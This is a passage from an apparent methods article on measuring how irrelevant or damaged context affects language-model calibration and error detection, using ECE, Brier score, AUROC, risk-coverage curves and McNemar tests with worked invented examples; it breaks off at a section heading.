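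On average, the share of wrong answers that came with high confidence rose from 17.08% with undamaged inputs to 31.53% when text, pictures and sound were all damaged. It rose for all four models, most steeply for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 11.5% to 28.0%. The prompt always included a warning that some of the evidence might be damaged.

Multiplying each model's share of errors made with high confidence by its error rate gives an estimate of its high-confidence error rate. The average rises from about 4% to 9–10%, depending on which damaged versions the confidence figures come from. This rate more than doubled, even though the share slightly less than doubled, because the damage also caused more errors overall.

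These numbers are based on few answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only about 43 of the undamaged questions wrong, so its 11.5% represents about five confident errors. Damage can also destroy the evidence for the correct answer. Reviewers who audited a sample of the most heavily damaged questions judged the original answer still defensible in only 84.8% of them, so some of the apparent confident errors may be reasonable answers to questions that had effectively changed.

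The increase to 31.53% comes from damage to the evidence, so it doesn't measure the effect of irrelevant text. Kang and colleagues came closer to measuring that in a separate test, where they left the original evidence intact and added unrelated material, such as a soundtrack from elsewhere or frames from another video. In some cases they added misleading text, which may have argued for a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 13.10 points. The results table lists a calibration error of 10.54 beside this drop, but that figure matches the average for the damaged inputs, so it probably doesn't describe the test with unrelated material. Kang and colleagues don't report the number of confident errors in that test.

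## Measuring the shift in calibration error

The high-confidence error rate only covers answers above a threshold. Expected calibration error (ECE) covers every answer. To calculate it, an experimenter sorts the answers into bins, which are groups with similar confidence, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the bin's mean confidence and acc_b is the share of its answers that are right. The model in the invented table uses only three confidence scores, so each can have its own bin. In the confident case, the 0.95 bin holds 680 of the 1,000 answers, and 590 of them are right. Its accuracy is 0.8676, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.0824, and it adds 0.68 × 0.0824 = 0.0560 to the ECE.

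| Confidence | Clean arm | Hesitant case | Confident case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 × 0.0000 = 0.0000 | 0.50 × 0.0000 = 0.0000 | 0.68 × 0.0824 = 0.0560 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.0100 = 0.0025 | 0.25 × 0.0100 = 0.0025 | 0.20 × 0.1000 = 0.0200 |
| 0.55 | 0.15 × 0.0167 = 0.0025 | 0.25 × 0.0900 = 0.0225 | 0.12 × 0.0500 = 0.0060 |
| ECE | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.082 |

Irrelevant context raises ECE by 0.020 in the hesitant case and 0.077 in the confident case. Nearly all of the ECE in the hesitant case comes from answers with 0.55 confidence, which a person would probably check anyway, while about two thirds of the ECE in the confident case comes from answers with 0.95 confidence. The total ECE doesn't show this difference, so the per-bin results are worth publishing too.

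### How a fall in accuracy changes ECE

ECE can rise even if the model's confidence doesn't change at all, because it compares confidence with accuracy and the accuracy may have fallen. The link is exact when every bin is overconfident. Then conf_b − acc_b is never negative, the absolute value does nothing, and

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × conf_b − Σ (n_b / N) × acc_b = mean confidence − accuracy.

The right-hand side is the signed confidence gap. Underconfident bins add to ECE but offset overconfident bins in the signed gap, so ECE is at least as large as the absolute value of the signed gap. In the clean arm, the model is slightly underconfident at 0.75 and slightly overconfident at 0.55, so its signed gap is zero but its ECE is 0.005.

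Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove the same limit in a form that separates right answers from wrong ones. They multiply the mean confidence in the wrong answers by the share of answers that are wrong, and the mean doubt (1 minus confidence) about the right answers by the share that are right, then subtract the second product from the first. In the confident case, this gives 0.777 × 0.22 − 0.114 × 0.78 = 0.082, which is again the signed gap.

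The signed gap is easy to split into a part due to accuracy and a part due to confidence:

| Change from the clean arm | Hesitant case | Confident case |
|---|---|---|
| Due to lower accuracy | +0.060 | +0.060 |
| Due to changed confidence | −0.040 | +0.022 |
| Total change in signed gap | +0.020 | +0.082 |

Almost three quarters of the increase in ECE in the confident case comes from lost accuracy. The model's mean confidence rose by just 2.2 points, but a paper that reported only the rise in ECE would give the impression that irrelevant text had made the model much more confident.

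The accuracy part can be large in real models. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, scored confidence by the average probability of the answer tokens. Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.042 and 95.8% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and an ECE of 0.190 and 81.0% accuracy on a harder set called GSMHard. In both cases ECE equals the error rate, as happens when a model has almost 100% confidence in every answer. ECE therefore more than quadrupled from GSM8K to GSMHard although confidence barely changed.

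Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar pattern across 36 combinations of models and datasets, with the ECE of the baseline scores rising substantially as accuracy fell. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. A model that always states 0.97 has an ECE of 0.02 at 95% accuracy and 0.17 at 80%. If irrelevant text causes that drop in accuracy, it has exposed overconfidence the model already had. Users still get confident errors more often, but the remedy may differ from the one for overconfidence caused by the text.

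ECE can also improve while the model gets worse. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 and gets 90% right, so it is underconfident and its ECE is 0.10. If irrelevant text lowers its accuracy to 80% and its confidence stays at 0.80, its ECE falls to 0, although it now makes twice as many mistakes. This starting level of underconfidence is realistic, since *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one group of answers with a stated confidence of 80.5% and an actual chance of being right of 92.0%.

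ECE should therefore always be reported with the signed gap, mean confidence and accuracy for both arms. Liu and colleagues found worse calibration with irrelevant passages and plotted mean confidence beside ECE.

### Choosing the bins

When confidence can take any value, the experimenter has to choose the bins. Equal-width bins cover equal parts of the scale, such as 0.8 to 0.9. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of factual knowledge, uses ten equal-width bins. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses ten equal-count bins, and Zollo and colleagues use twelve.

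Equal-count bins are usually better, because confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale, and equal-width bins then put most answers in one bin. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models with known calibration error and found that equal-count bins gave consistently more accurate estimates than equal-width bins.

Using too few bins hides errors that cancel. If the clean arm's answers at 0.55 and 0.75 share a bin, its 400 answers have a mean confidence of 0.675 and an accuracy of 67.5%, so the ECE falls from 0.005 to 0. Using too many bins leaves only a few answers in each. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted three months of daily rain forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got very different plots. Ma and colleagues found that ECE stayed fairly stable as they added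 bins, probably because their test sets were larger, with 300 to 1,319 questions.

Models often round their stated confidence to the nearest 5%, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, so many scores fall exactly on the edge of an equal-width bin. An answer at 90% is grouped with those at 85% if bins include their upper edge, or with those at 95% if they include their lower edge. With ten equal-count bins, if a model gives exactly 90% on more than a third of the questions, as the Llama 4 models did, that one score fills over three bins. The order of the answers in the file might decide which bin each one goes into. Giving every common score its own bin, as in the invented table, avoids both problems.

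Both arms also need the same bin edges, because otherwise part of the shift may come from the edges. With three bins in both arms, the hesitant case's ECE is 0.020 higher than the clean arm's, and the difference is still 0.020 when the lower two bins are merged in both arms. But with two bins in the clean arm and three in the distracted arm, it is 0.025. Software that forms equal-count bins separately for each arm can easily produce mismatched edges. The experimenter can instead pool the confidence scores from both arms, set the edges once, and only then look at which answers were right.

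### Upward bias in small samples

ECE tends to be too high when there are few answers. Even if a model's answers at 0.75 are right 75% of the time in the long run, a sample of 250 will rarely contain exactly that share of right answers. The absolute value turns a chance miss in either direction into a positive error. For a perfectly calibrated bin with confidence p and n answers, the average gap is about

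0.8 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

A perfectly calibrated model with the clean arm's mix of confidence scores would average an ECE of about 0.015 on 1,000 questions and 0.046 on 100. The clean arm's ECE of 0.005 is therefore not evidence of miscalibration.

Subtracting one arm's ECE from the other's doesn't remove the bias. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the bias can differ in size between models, and Roelofs and colleagues found that it was largest for well-calibrated ones. Suppose the clean arm is perfectly calibrated and the distracted arm has the gaps of the confident case. Chance would add about 0.015 to the clean arm's ECE but less than 0.001 to the distracted arm's. The measured shift would average about 0.068 when the true shift is 0.082, so the irrelevant text would look less harmful than it is.

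In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably, and many studies of language models have only a few hundred questions. The simulations used a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so these numbers are only a guide for the ordinary version.

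*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* reduces the bias in ECE by estimating it through simulation and subtracting it. To reduce the same bias, Roelofs and colleagues propose using equal-count bins, starting with two and adding more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. The signed gap doesn't need this kind of correction because chance errors in opposite directions cancel. Both measures still vary from sample to sample, so both need confidence intervals.

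### Reliability diagrams for two arms

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Points below the diagonal, where the two are equal, indicate overconfidence. To compare two arms, the experimenter draws both on the same axes with the same bins and adds a histogram of each arm's confidence scores underneath.

In the invented data, the clean arm's points lie almost on the diagonal. In the hesitant case, only the point at 0.55 moves, from 53% accuracy to 46%. In the confident case, all three points fall, from 95% to 87%, 76% to 65%, and 53% to 50%. The histograms show how many answers the model gave at each score. Without them, the diagram would not show that the hesitant model responded to the irrelevant text mainly by giving fewer answers at 0.95.

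Dimitriadis and colleagues describe two kinds of band that show how much of a pattern could be due to chance. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows how far a perfectly calibrated model's points would stray from it by chance. A confidence band surrounds the measured curve and shows how precise that estimate is. Neither can settle whether the two arms differ, because both arms contain the same questions and the bands are computed separately for each arm.

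They also propose using isotonic regression to avoid choosing bins. It merges neighboring groups of answers until accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so everyone who analyzes the same data gets the same diagram. This removes dips caused by chance, but it would also flatten a real one. If irrelevant text made answers at 0.95 confidence less accurate than those at 0.75, it would merge the two groups into a horizontal line. The experiment is meant to detect this kind of damage, so the ordinary bins should be plotted too.

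### The Brier score as a check

The Brier score is the average of (c − z)², where c is an answer's confidence and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and computing it doesn't require choosing bins. A right answer with confidence 0.97 adds 0.0009 to the sum, a wrong answer at 0.55 adds 0.3025, and a wrong answer at 0.97 adds 0.9409.

The Brier score can detect a drop in accuracy that ECE misses. If confidence stays at 0.80 while accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, ECE improves from 0.10 to 0, but the Brier score worsens from 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.10 to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

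The score also splits into three parts, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives bin by bin:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- **Reliability** is the weighted average of (conf_b − acc_b)². It measures calibration, as ECE does, and lower is better despite the name.
- **Resolution** is the weighted average of (acc_b − overall accuracy)². It is high when some bins are much more accurate than others.
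- **Uncertainty** is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so it depends only on overall accuracy.

| | Clean arm | Hesitant case | Confident case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.0069 |
| Resolution | 0.0230 | 0.0402 | 0.0180 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1344 | 0.1716 | 0.1716 |
| Brier score | 0.1115 | 0.1335 | 0.1605 |

The Brier score gets worse by 0.022 in the hesitant case and 0.049 in the confident case. Lower accuracy adds the same 0.037 to both through the uncertainty term. In the hesitant case, better resolution offsets almost half of that because the model moved many of its wrong answers to a confidence of 0.55. In the confident case, calibration and resolution both get worse.

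Changes in accuracy can also make the Brier score misleading, because its uncertainty term is largest at 50% accuracy. If accuracy falls from 50% to 20%, that term shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16, and the total can improve even though the model gets many more answers wrong. The experimenter should report the three parts along with the total. The split is exact only if all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, as they do here.

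Unlike ECE, the Brier score can be compared one question at a time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does this for pairs of forecasting models by subtracting their squared errors on each question and averaging the differences. This removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. The same calculation works for comparing a model's answers with and without irrelevant context. If a model correctly answers 96 without the shelves and incorrectly answers 101 with them, both at 0.97 confidence, that item's difference is 0.9409 − 0.0009 = 0.94. The average excludes pairs missing either score, because filling in missing scores would bias the result.

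In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) object to measuring answers and confidence separately, because what matters to a user is the final decision to accept or reject an answer. They instead average the penalty for those decisions over many possible penalties for rejecting an answer. In one version (n = 1, with no limit on the number of possible answers), the result equals the Brier score plus the error rate, which is 0.27 for the clean arm, 0.35 for the hesitant case and 0.38 for the confident case. This single score is useful for choosing between systems, but less so for finding out what irrelevant text does to confidence, because it combines the loss of accuracy with the change in confidence.

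### Applying a correction from the clean arm

Some operators correct a model's confidence before using it. The simplest correction replaces each score with the accuracy of earlier answers that had the same score. In the clean arm, it leaves 0.95 unchanged, changes 0.75 to 0.76 and 0.55 to 0.533, and brings ECE to 0. Applying the same correction to the distracted arm lowers ECE from 0.025 to 0.018 in the hesitant case but leaves it at 0.082 in the confident case.

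The correction helps more if the model was already overconfident on clean questions. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and gets 80% of the clean questions right. The correction changes 0.95 to 0.80. If irrelevant text then lowers accuracy to 70%, ECE is 0.10 with the correction and 0.25 without it. The correction removes the original overconfidence of 0.15, and the remaining 0.10 is the drop in accuracy caused by the irrelevant text.

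Ma and colleagues ran this kind of test with GSM8K and the harder GSMHard. They used isotonic regression to learn a correction on one dataset and applied it unchanged to the other. The table shows ECE on the dataset the correction was applied to. The last column shows ECE when the correction was learned on the same dataset as the test questions.

| Model and direction | No correction | Transferred correction | Correction from same dataset |
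|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, easy to hard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-4B, easy to hard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard to easy | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to easy | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.019 |

Moving from clean to distracted questions is like moving from easy to hard ones, so a correction fitted on the clean arm would probably remove some of the error but leave much of it. Results from other kinds of change are broadly similar. Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a single number chosen on ordinary data. ECE was low on slightly distorted images but rose significantly as the distortion increased. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), the same method only partly reduced Mistral-7B's overconfidence on unfamiliar data, and accuracy in the high-confidence bins stayed below the model's confidence.

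A transferred correction can even make calibration worse. Zollo and colleagues corrected token probabilities based on how often two answers to the same question agreed. On math questions like those used to learn the correction, it cut average ECE from 0.102 to 0.045. When they learned it on one math dataset and applied it to another, ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the uncorrected scores. The correction still helped when transferred between languages or between sets of factual questions.

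All these tests changed the questions or the images. Paired items keep the question and add only irrelevant text, so a correction might transfer better. Ma and colleagues list long contexts and earlier conversation among the conditions whose effects are still unresolved.

To test this with paired items, the experimenter can divide the questions at random into two halves, keeping both versions of each question together. The experimenter learns the correction from the clean answers in one half and applies it to both arms of the other half. A second correction, learned from the distracted answers in the first half, shows how much of the remaining error any such correction could remove. Ma and colleagues found that 50 graded answers were often enough to learn a useful correction. Easier datasets needed more, because a small sample of mostly right answers contains few confident errors to learn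 from. The clean arm is usually easier, so it may well need more than 50.

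## Measuring the loss of error detection

A company that acts on confident answers and checks the rest needs wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones. Error-detection AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one from the same arm, counting a tie as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and 1 means it always ranks them higher.

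The clean arm of the invented table has 840 right answers and 160 wrong ones, which makes 134,400 pairs. The right answers score as follows:

- At 0.95, each of the 570 right answers beats 130 wrong answers and ties with 30, so they score 570 × (130 + 15) = 82,650.
- At 0.75, each of the 190 right answers beats 70 and ties with 60, so they score 190 × (70 + 30) = 19,000.
- At 0.55, each of the 80 right answers ties with 70 and beats none, so they score 80 × 35 = 2,800.

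Dividing the total of 104,450 by 134,400 gives an AUROC of 0.777. The same calculation gives 0.802 for the hesitant case and 0.684 for the confident case. Accuracy fell by six points in both cases, but error detection got slightly better in the hesitant case and much worse in the confident one.

### What a ranking leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Suppose irrelevant text left every answer unchanged but raised confidence scores of 0.95 to 0.99, 0.75 to 0.92 and 0.55 to 0.85. The order is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.777. But ECE rises from 0.005 to 0.112, and the number of wrong answers with confidence above 0.9 rises from 30 to 90.

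The reverse can happen too. Model A, which gave every answer a confidence of 0.70 and got 70% right, has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

Some researchers prefer AUROC because it doesn't depend on the scale of the confidence scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because stated confidence often has the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. AUROC is reasonable for comparing kinds of confidence score, but it hides the inflation in confidence that irrelevant text might cause.

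Real models often give badly inflated confidence scores that still rank their answers fairly well. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331 for Microsoft-Decision-1. Xie and colleagues found similar results for Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.775 and an ECE of 0.411.

A model with a higher AUROC can still make many more confident errors. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) analyzed 1,273 answers from each of several models. Mercury Decide had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.784 for Kev 4B. Yet Mercury Decide gave 77 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.90 or more, while Kev 4B gave 6. Kev 4B gave only 199 answers in total at that confidence level, compared with 1,042 for Mercury Decide.

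### Ties

Because there are only three possible scores, 25% of pairs tie in the clean arm and 38% in the confident case. The AUROC therefore depends heavily on how the software treats ties. Counting them as wins would raise the clean arm's AUROC to 0.904, and counting them as losses would lower it to 0.650. A script that sorts the answers and leaves tied ones in file order could produce any value in between.

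Stated confidence is far coarser than this when it saturates, meaning that nearly every answer gets about the same high score. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions. Their AUROCs ran from 0.527 to 0.683, but in most of the models even this weak ranking came from the few answers with a confidence below 95, so a company can do little with such scores.

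*Reasoning Shift* ran into the same problem when it asked for a number from 0 to 99. The model mostly chose 98 or 99, and it chose 99 more often when the added context was present. With only two scores, the formula becomes very simple:

AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) / 2,

where a is the share of right answers with the higher score and b is the share of wrong answers with it. If a is 70% and b is 40%, the AUROC is 0.65. Should irrelevant text raise both by 20 points, the AUROC would stay at 0.65, although 60% of the errors would now have the top score. Should it raise them to 90% and 80%, the AUROC would fall to 0.55. The share of tied pairs in each arm is worth reporting next to the AUROC, because a model that moves most of its answers to one score will lose discrimination this way.

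### From AUROC to a working threshold

A company uses a single threshold, so it needs to know how many right and wrong answers it keeps at that threshold. The table shows the share of right answers kept, then the share of wrong answers kept.

| Threshold | Clean arm | Hesitant case | Confident case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 67.9% / 18.8% | 60.9% / 11.4% | 75.6% / 40.9% |
| 0.7 | 90.5% / 56.3% | 85.3% / 38.6% | 92.3% / 72.7% |

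At a threshold of 0.9, a slightly larger share of right answers passes in the confident case than in the clean arm, and the share of wrong answers that passes is more than twice as large.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of right answers kept against the share of wrong answers kept at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. Ties appear as diagonal lines on the curve, and *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* explains that the area under those lines equals the result of counting pairs. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones that no company would choose, the results should also include the two shares at the working threshold.

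A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen on clean questions will keep working. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested Jev and five versions of Laya, and their confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96. But thresholds set on clean text, meant to guarantee a certain accuracy among the accepted answers, failed once the text contained ordinary typing mistakes. A threshold set in English to give Jev 95% accuracy did so in only 8 of 51 other language versions. A stray paragraph may do less harm than typing mistakes, which damage the question itself, but companies usually set their thresholds on clean examples too.

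### Risk-coverage curves

If a company can check only a fixed number of answers, a risk-coverage curve is more useful. Coverage is the share of answers the company accepts, starting from the most confident, and risk is again the error rate among them. In the invented data, at 80% coverage, the risk is 9.8% in the clean arm, 14.0% in the hesitant case and 16.5% in the confident case. At 50% coverage, the risk is 5.0%, 5.0% and 13.2%, respectively. When answers tie in confidence at the cutoff, those accepted are counted at the tied group's average error rate.

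Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. AURC depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so it can rise just because the model makes more mistakes. If confidence were useless, for example, AURC would on average equal the error rate.

*Does System One Transfer?* (2026) tested how well Jev recognized sentiment and emotion in Indonesian and the country's regional languages. On regional languages, ECE was lower in two of three comparisons and not clearly different in the third, but AURC was higher in all three, by 0.039 to 0.090. The paper concludes that confidence separated right from wrong answers less well on these languages. That may be true, but Jev was also less accurate on many of them, and lower accuracy alone would raise AURC. AUROC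 for each language would help show whether the separation was also worse.

AURC also gives much more weight to the most confident errors. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to dividing the number of errors by the number of accepted answers. If the only wrong answer is ranked first, the risk is 100% when the company accepts one answer, 50% when it accepts two, and so on. With 1,000 answers, an error ranked first adds about three times as much to AURC as one ranked hundredth. In one of the paper's examples, the most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or had the wrong label. Faulty paired items could distort AURC in the same way.

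They propose dividing the accepted errors by all the questions instead. That is the high-confidence error rate, and averaging it over all levels of coverage gives a measure they call AUGRC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)².

The clean arm scores 0.043, the hesitant case 0.058 and the confident case 0.078. If accuracy had fallen to 78% while AUROC stayed at the clean arm's level, the formula would give 0.062. The hesitant case is a little better than that because its ranking improved, and the confident case is clearly worse.

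### When the size of the score matters

AURC and AUGRC, like AUROC, don't change if every score rises but the order stays the same. Estienne and colleagues consider this a major flaw in AURC, because people read confidence as a probability. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 455 trivia questions whose answers they had marked by hand. Stated confidence and the probability of the answer's tokens had almost the same AURC (0.024 and 0.025). On ECUAS, their own measure, stated confidence scored 0.462, much worse than token probability at 0.272 (lower is better).

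Those two figures use the version with n = 0, which they recommend when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. With no limit on the number of possible answers, a right answer with confidence c costs 1 − c, and a wrong one costs

(1 − c) − ln(1 − c).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1.25 at a confidence of 0.55 and 3.05 at 0.95. The average penalty is 0.389 in the clean arm, 0.466 in the hesitant case and 0.553 in the confident case. These averages separate the two distracted cases more sharply than the n = 1 version does.

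A wrong answer at 100% confidence would receive an infinite penalty, so the experimenter has to cap the scores, at 0.99 for example, and the choice of cap will affect the result. Estienne and colleagues also accept that ECUAS may not suit someone who chooses the threshold by testing it on graded answers and doesn't need the scores to be probabilities. A ranking measure is enough for that person as long as the scores don't shift later, but irrelevant text may well shift them.

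### Different errors in each arm

A fall in AUROC is hard to explain because the two arms contain different errors. The model could be making new errors with high confidence, or it could be more confident in errors it also makes without the added context.

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) raised this problem for image classifiers in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They conclude that AUROCs can't be compared directly between models, because each model makes its own mistakes and its AUROC therefore measures success at a different task. Estienne and colleagues likewise say that comparing two systems whose answers differ is like comparing them on two different datasets. The objection applies to the clean and distracted arms wherever the answers have changed, even though both arms use the same model.

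The difficulty comes from which errors the irrelevant text adds and what confidence they get, not from the number of errors. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) notes that AUROC doesn't depend on how common correct and wrong answers are. Among 523 image classifiers in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03.

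Suppose that in the confident case 60 right answers became wrong and no wrong answers became right. The distracted arm then has 160 old errors and 60 new ones. The table shows two ways to divide these 220 errors among the confidence levels 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55.

| | Old errors | New errors | AUROC, old errors | AUROC, new errors | AUROC, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New errors look certain | 32 / 68 / 60 | 58 / 2 / 0 | 0.793 | 0.394 | 0.684 |
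| Old errors look more certain | 80 / 45 / 35 | 10 / 25 / 25 | 0.636 | 0.814 | 0.684 |

The two rows have the same overall AUROC but nearly opposite problems. In the first row, confidence still detects the old errors about as well as before, but nearly all the new errors have the top score of 0.95, as most right answers do, so no threshold can separate the two. In the second row, confidence detects the new errors easily but has become much worse at detecting the old ones.

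Three analyses can tell these situations apart. One computes AUROC in each arm using only the items that were right in both arms or wrong in both. The items and their marks are then the same in both arms, so any change in AUROC comes from the scores. If the clean scores of the 60 flipped answers were spread in about the same proportions as those of other right answers, the clean AUROC for these items is 0.778. It barely changes in the first row and drops to 0.636 in the second. A model can give different wrong answers in the two arms, such as 92 and 101, and each score then refers to a different answer, so the analysis is worth repeating without those items.

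Another analysis uses the distracted scores to compare only the new errors with the answers that stayed right. This gives the 0.394 and 0.814 in the table. A company can use this analysis to see whether its usual check would catch the mistakes that irrelevant text causes.

The last measure tests whether clean confidence predicts which answers will flip. Using only the items that were right in the clean arm, it computes how often an answer that stays right had higher clean confidence than one that becomes wrong. If 40 of the 60 flipped answers had a clean score of 0.95, 14 had 0.75 and 6 had 0.55, the result is 0.51, so clean confidence gives no useful warning. If the counts were 10, 20 and 30 instead, the result would be 0.82, and the company could send the questions most likely to flip to a person in advance.

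Chance can make this prediction look better than it is. An answer that the model gets right half the time may be right in the clean run and wrong in the next, regardless of the added text. Such answers often have low confidence, so low confidence will appear to predict the effect of the text. Zhang and colleagues met a related problem. They found a correlation of 0.21 between uncertainty on clean questions and the size of the change when they measured the two on separate trials, but 0.66 in one version of the calculation that used the same trials for both. The second clean run can help check for this problem. If clean confidence predicts flips between the two clean runs as well as it predicts flips in the distracted arm, it is probably picking out unstable answers rather than answers that are sensitive to irrelevant text.

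### Noticing bad context and predicting failure

A signal can show that something is wrong with the context without showing whether the answer is wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, measured the two separately. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made 900 corrupted versions by replacing the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. The wrong results included ones that were off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. They tested four small models, one both with and without extended reasoning.

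The main signal was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs from 0.985 to 0.997. But it predicted failure no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Failure here means a wrong answer with the corrupted context and a right answer with the matched clean one.

The models' outward signs of uncertainty didn't help much in detecting errors either. For the two Llama models, uncertainty based on token probabilities predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.417 and 0.411. Both values are below 0.5, which means the models tended to be more certain of the answers that failed. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the replies collapsed to two extreme values with indistinguishable error rates.

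Using the matched clean record is better than counting every wrong answer, because it excludes problems the model couldn't solve anyway. But the formula, as written, puts those problems in the comparison group with the answers that stayed right. The models got only 23% to 31% of the clean problems right without extended reasoning, so most of that group may be problems they failed both times. Restricting the test to problems the models got right in the clean version would avoid this.

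The sample of failures is also small. Judging from the reported counts, each condition probably had about 86 problems, so at most 27 answers could have gone from right to wrong. With so few failures, the AUROC could miss a modest ability to predict them, but not one anywhere near the 0.98 for detecting corruption. The corruption also isn't irrelevant context, because a wrong intermediate result supports a wrong final answer.

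Detecting that a question mentions the five shelves is much easier than telling whether the model will add them to the pencils. Experimenters should therefore compute AUROC separately for each arm. The distracted arm contains more errors, so if the two arms were pooled, a score that simply drops whenever extra text is present would look useful, even though it would not separate right answers from wrong ones within the distracted arm.

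## Testing whether the change is real

In the confident case, high-confidence errors rise from 30 to 90 in 1,000 questions, an increase of 6.0 percentage points. Another 1,000 questions, or the same ones asked on another day, would give somewhat different counts. The uncertainty in the increase depends on which questions changed, as well as on the two totals.

### Why pairing helps

Suppose 20 items are high-confidence errors in both arms, 10 only in the clean arm and 70 only in the distracted arm. The 20 shared errors cancel, so the rise comes from the other 80 items and equals (70 − 10) / 1,000 = 6.0 percentage points.

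McNemar's test measures how surprising that 70–10 split would be if irrelevant text made high-confidence errors neither more nor less common. Each of the 80 items would then be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With b errors only in the clean arm and c only in the distracted arm, the statistic is

(c − b)² / (c + b) = 60² / 80 = 45.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so it is a very poor explanation for 45. The 95% interval, a range that would contain the true rise in about 95% of such experiments, is

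6.0 points ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)² / N) / N,

where N is the number of items. This gives ±1.7 points, or a rise of 4.3 to 7.7. An analyst who wrongly treated the arms as two unrelated sets of questions would get ±2.1.

Pairing helps more with accuracy, because most items are right in both arms. If 100 items go from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 6.0 points and McNemar's statistic is 60² / 140 = 25.7. The interval around that drop is ±2.3 points with pairing and ±3.4 without it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this kind of gain "free" because it requires no extra data.

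Small studies may have only a handful of high-confidence errors, and the choice of McNemar test version then matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real effect and at most 100 pairs. The exact version, the traditional choice for small samples, wrongly found an effect only 2% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%. A test this strict is also more likely to miss real effects. The version with a common "continuity correction", which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, was just as strict.

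They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value (the chance of a split at least this uneven if there is no effect). In one of their medical examples, 7 children developed an airway problem after a transplant and 1 recovered from one. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 cutoff.

McNemar's statistic, like the net change in accuracy, misses flips that cancel out, but it can detect when flips consistently favor one direction, even if the net change is small. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), changing the prompt moved one model's accuracy on a breast-density task by 1.8 points, yet the imbalance between flips in each direction was statistically significant.

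### The table of transitions

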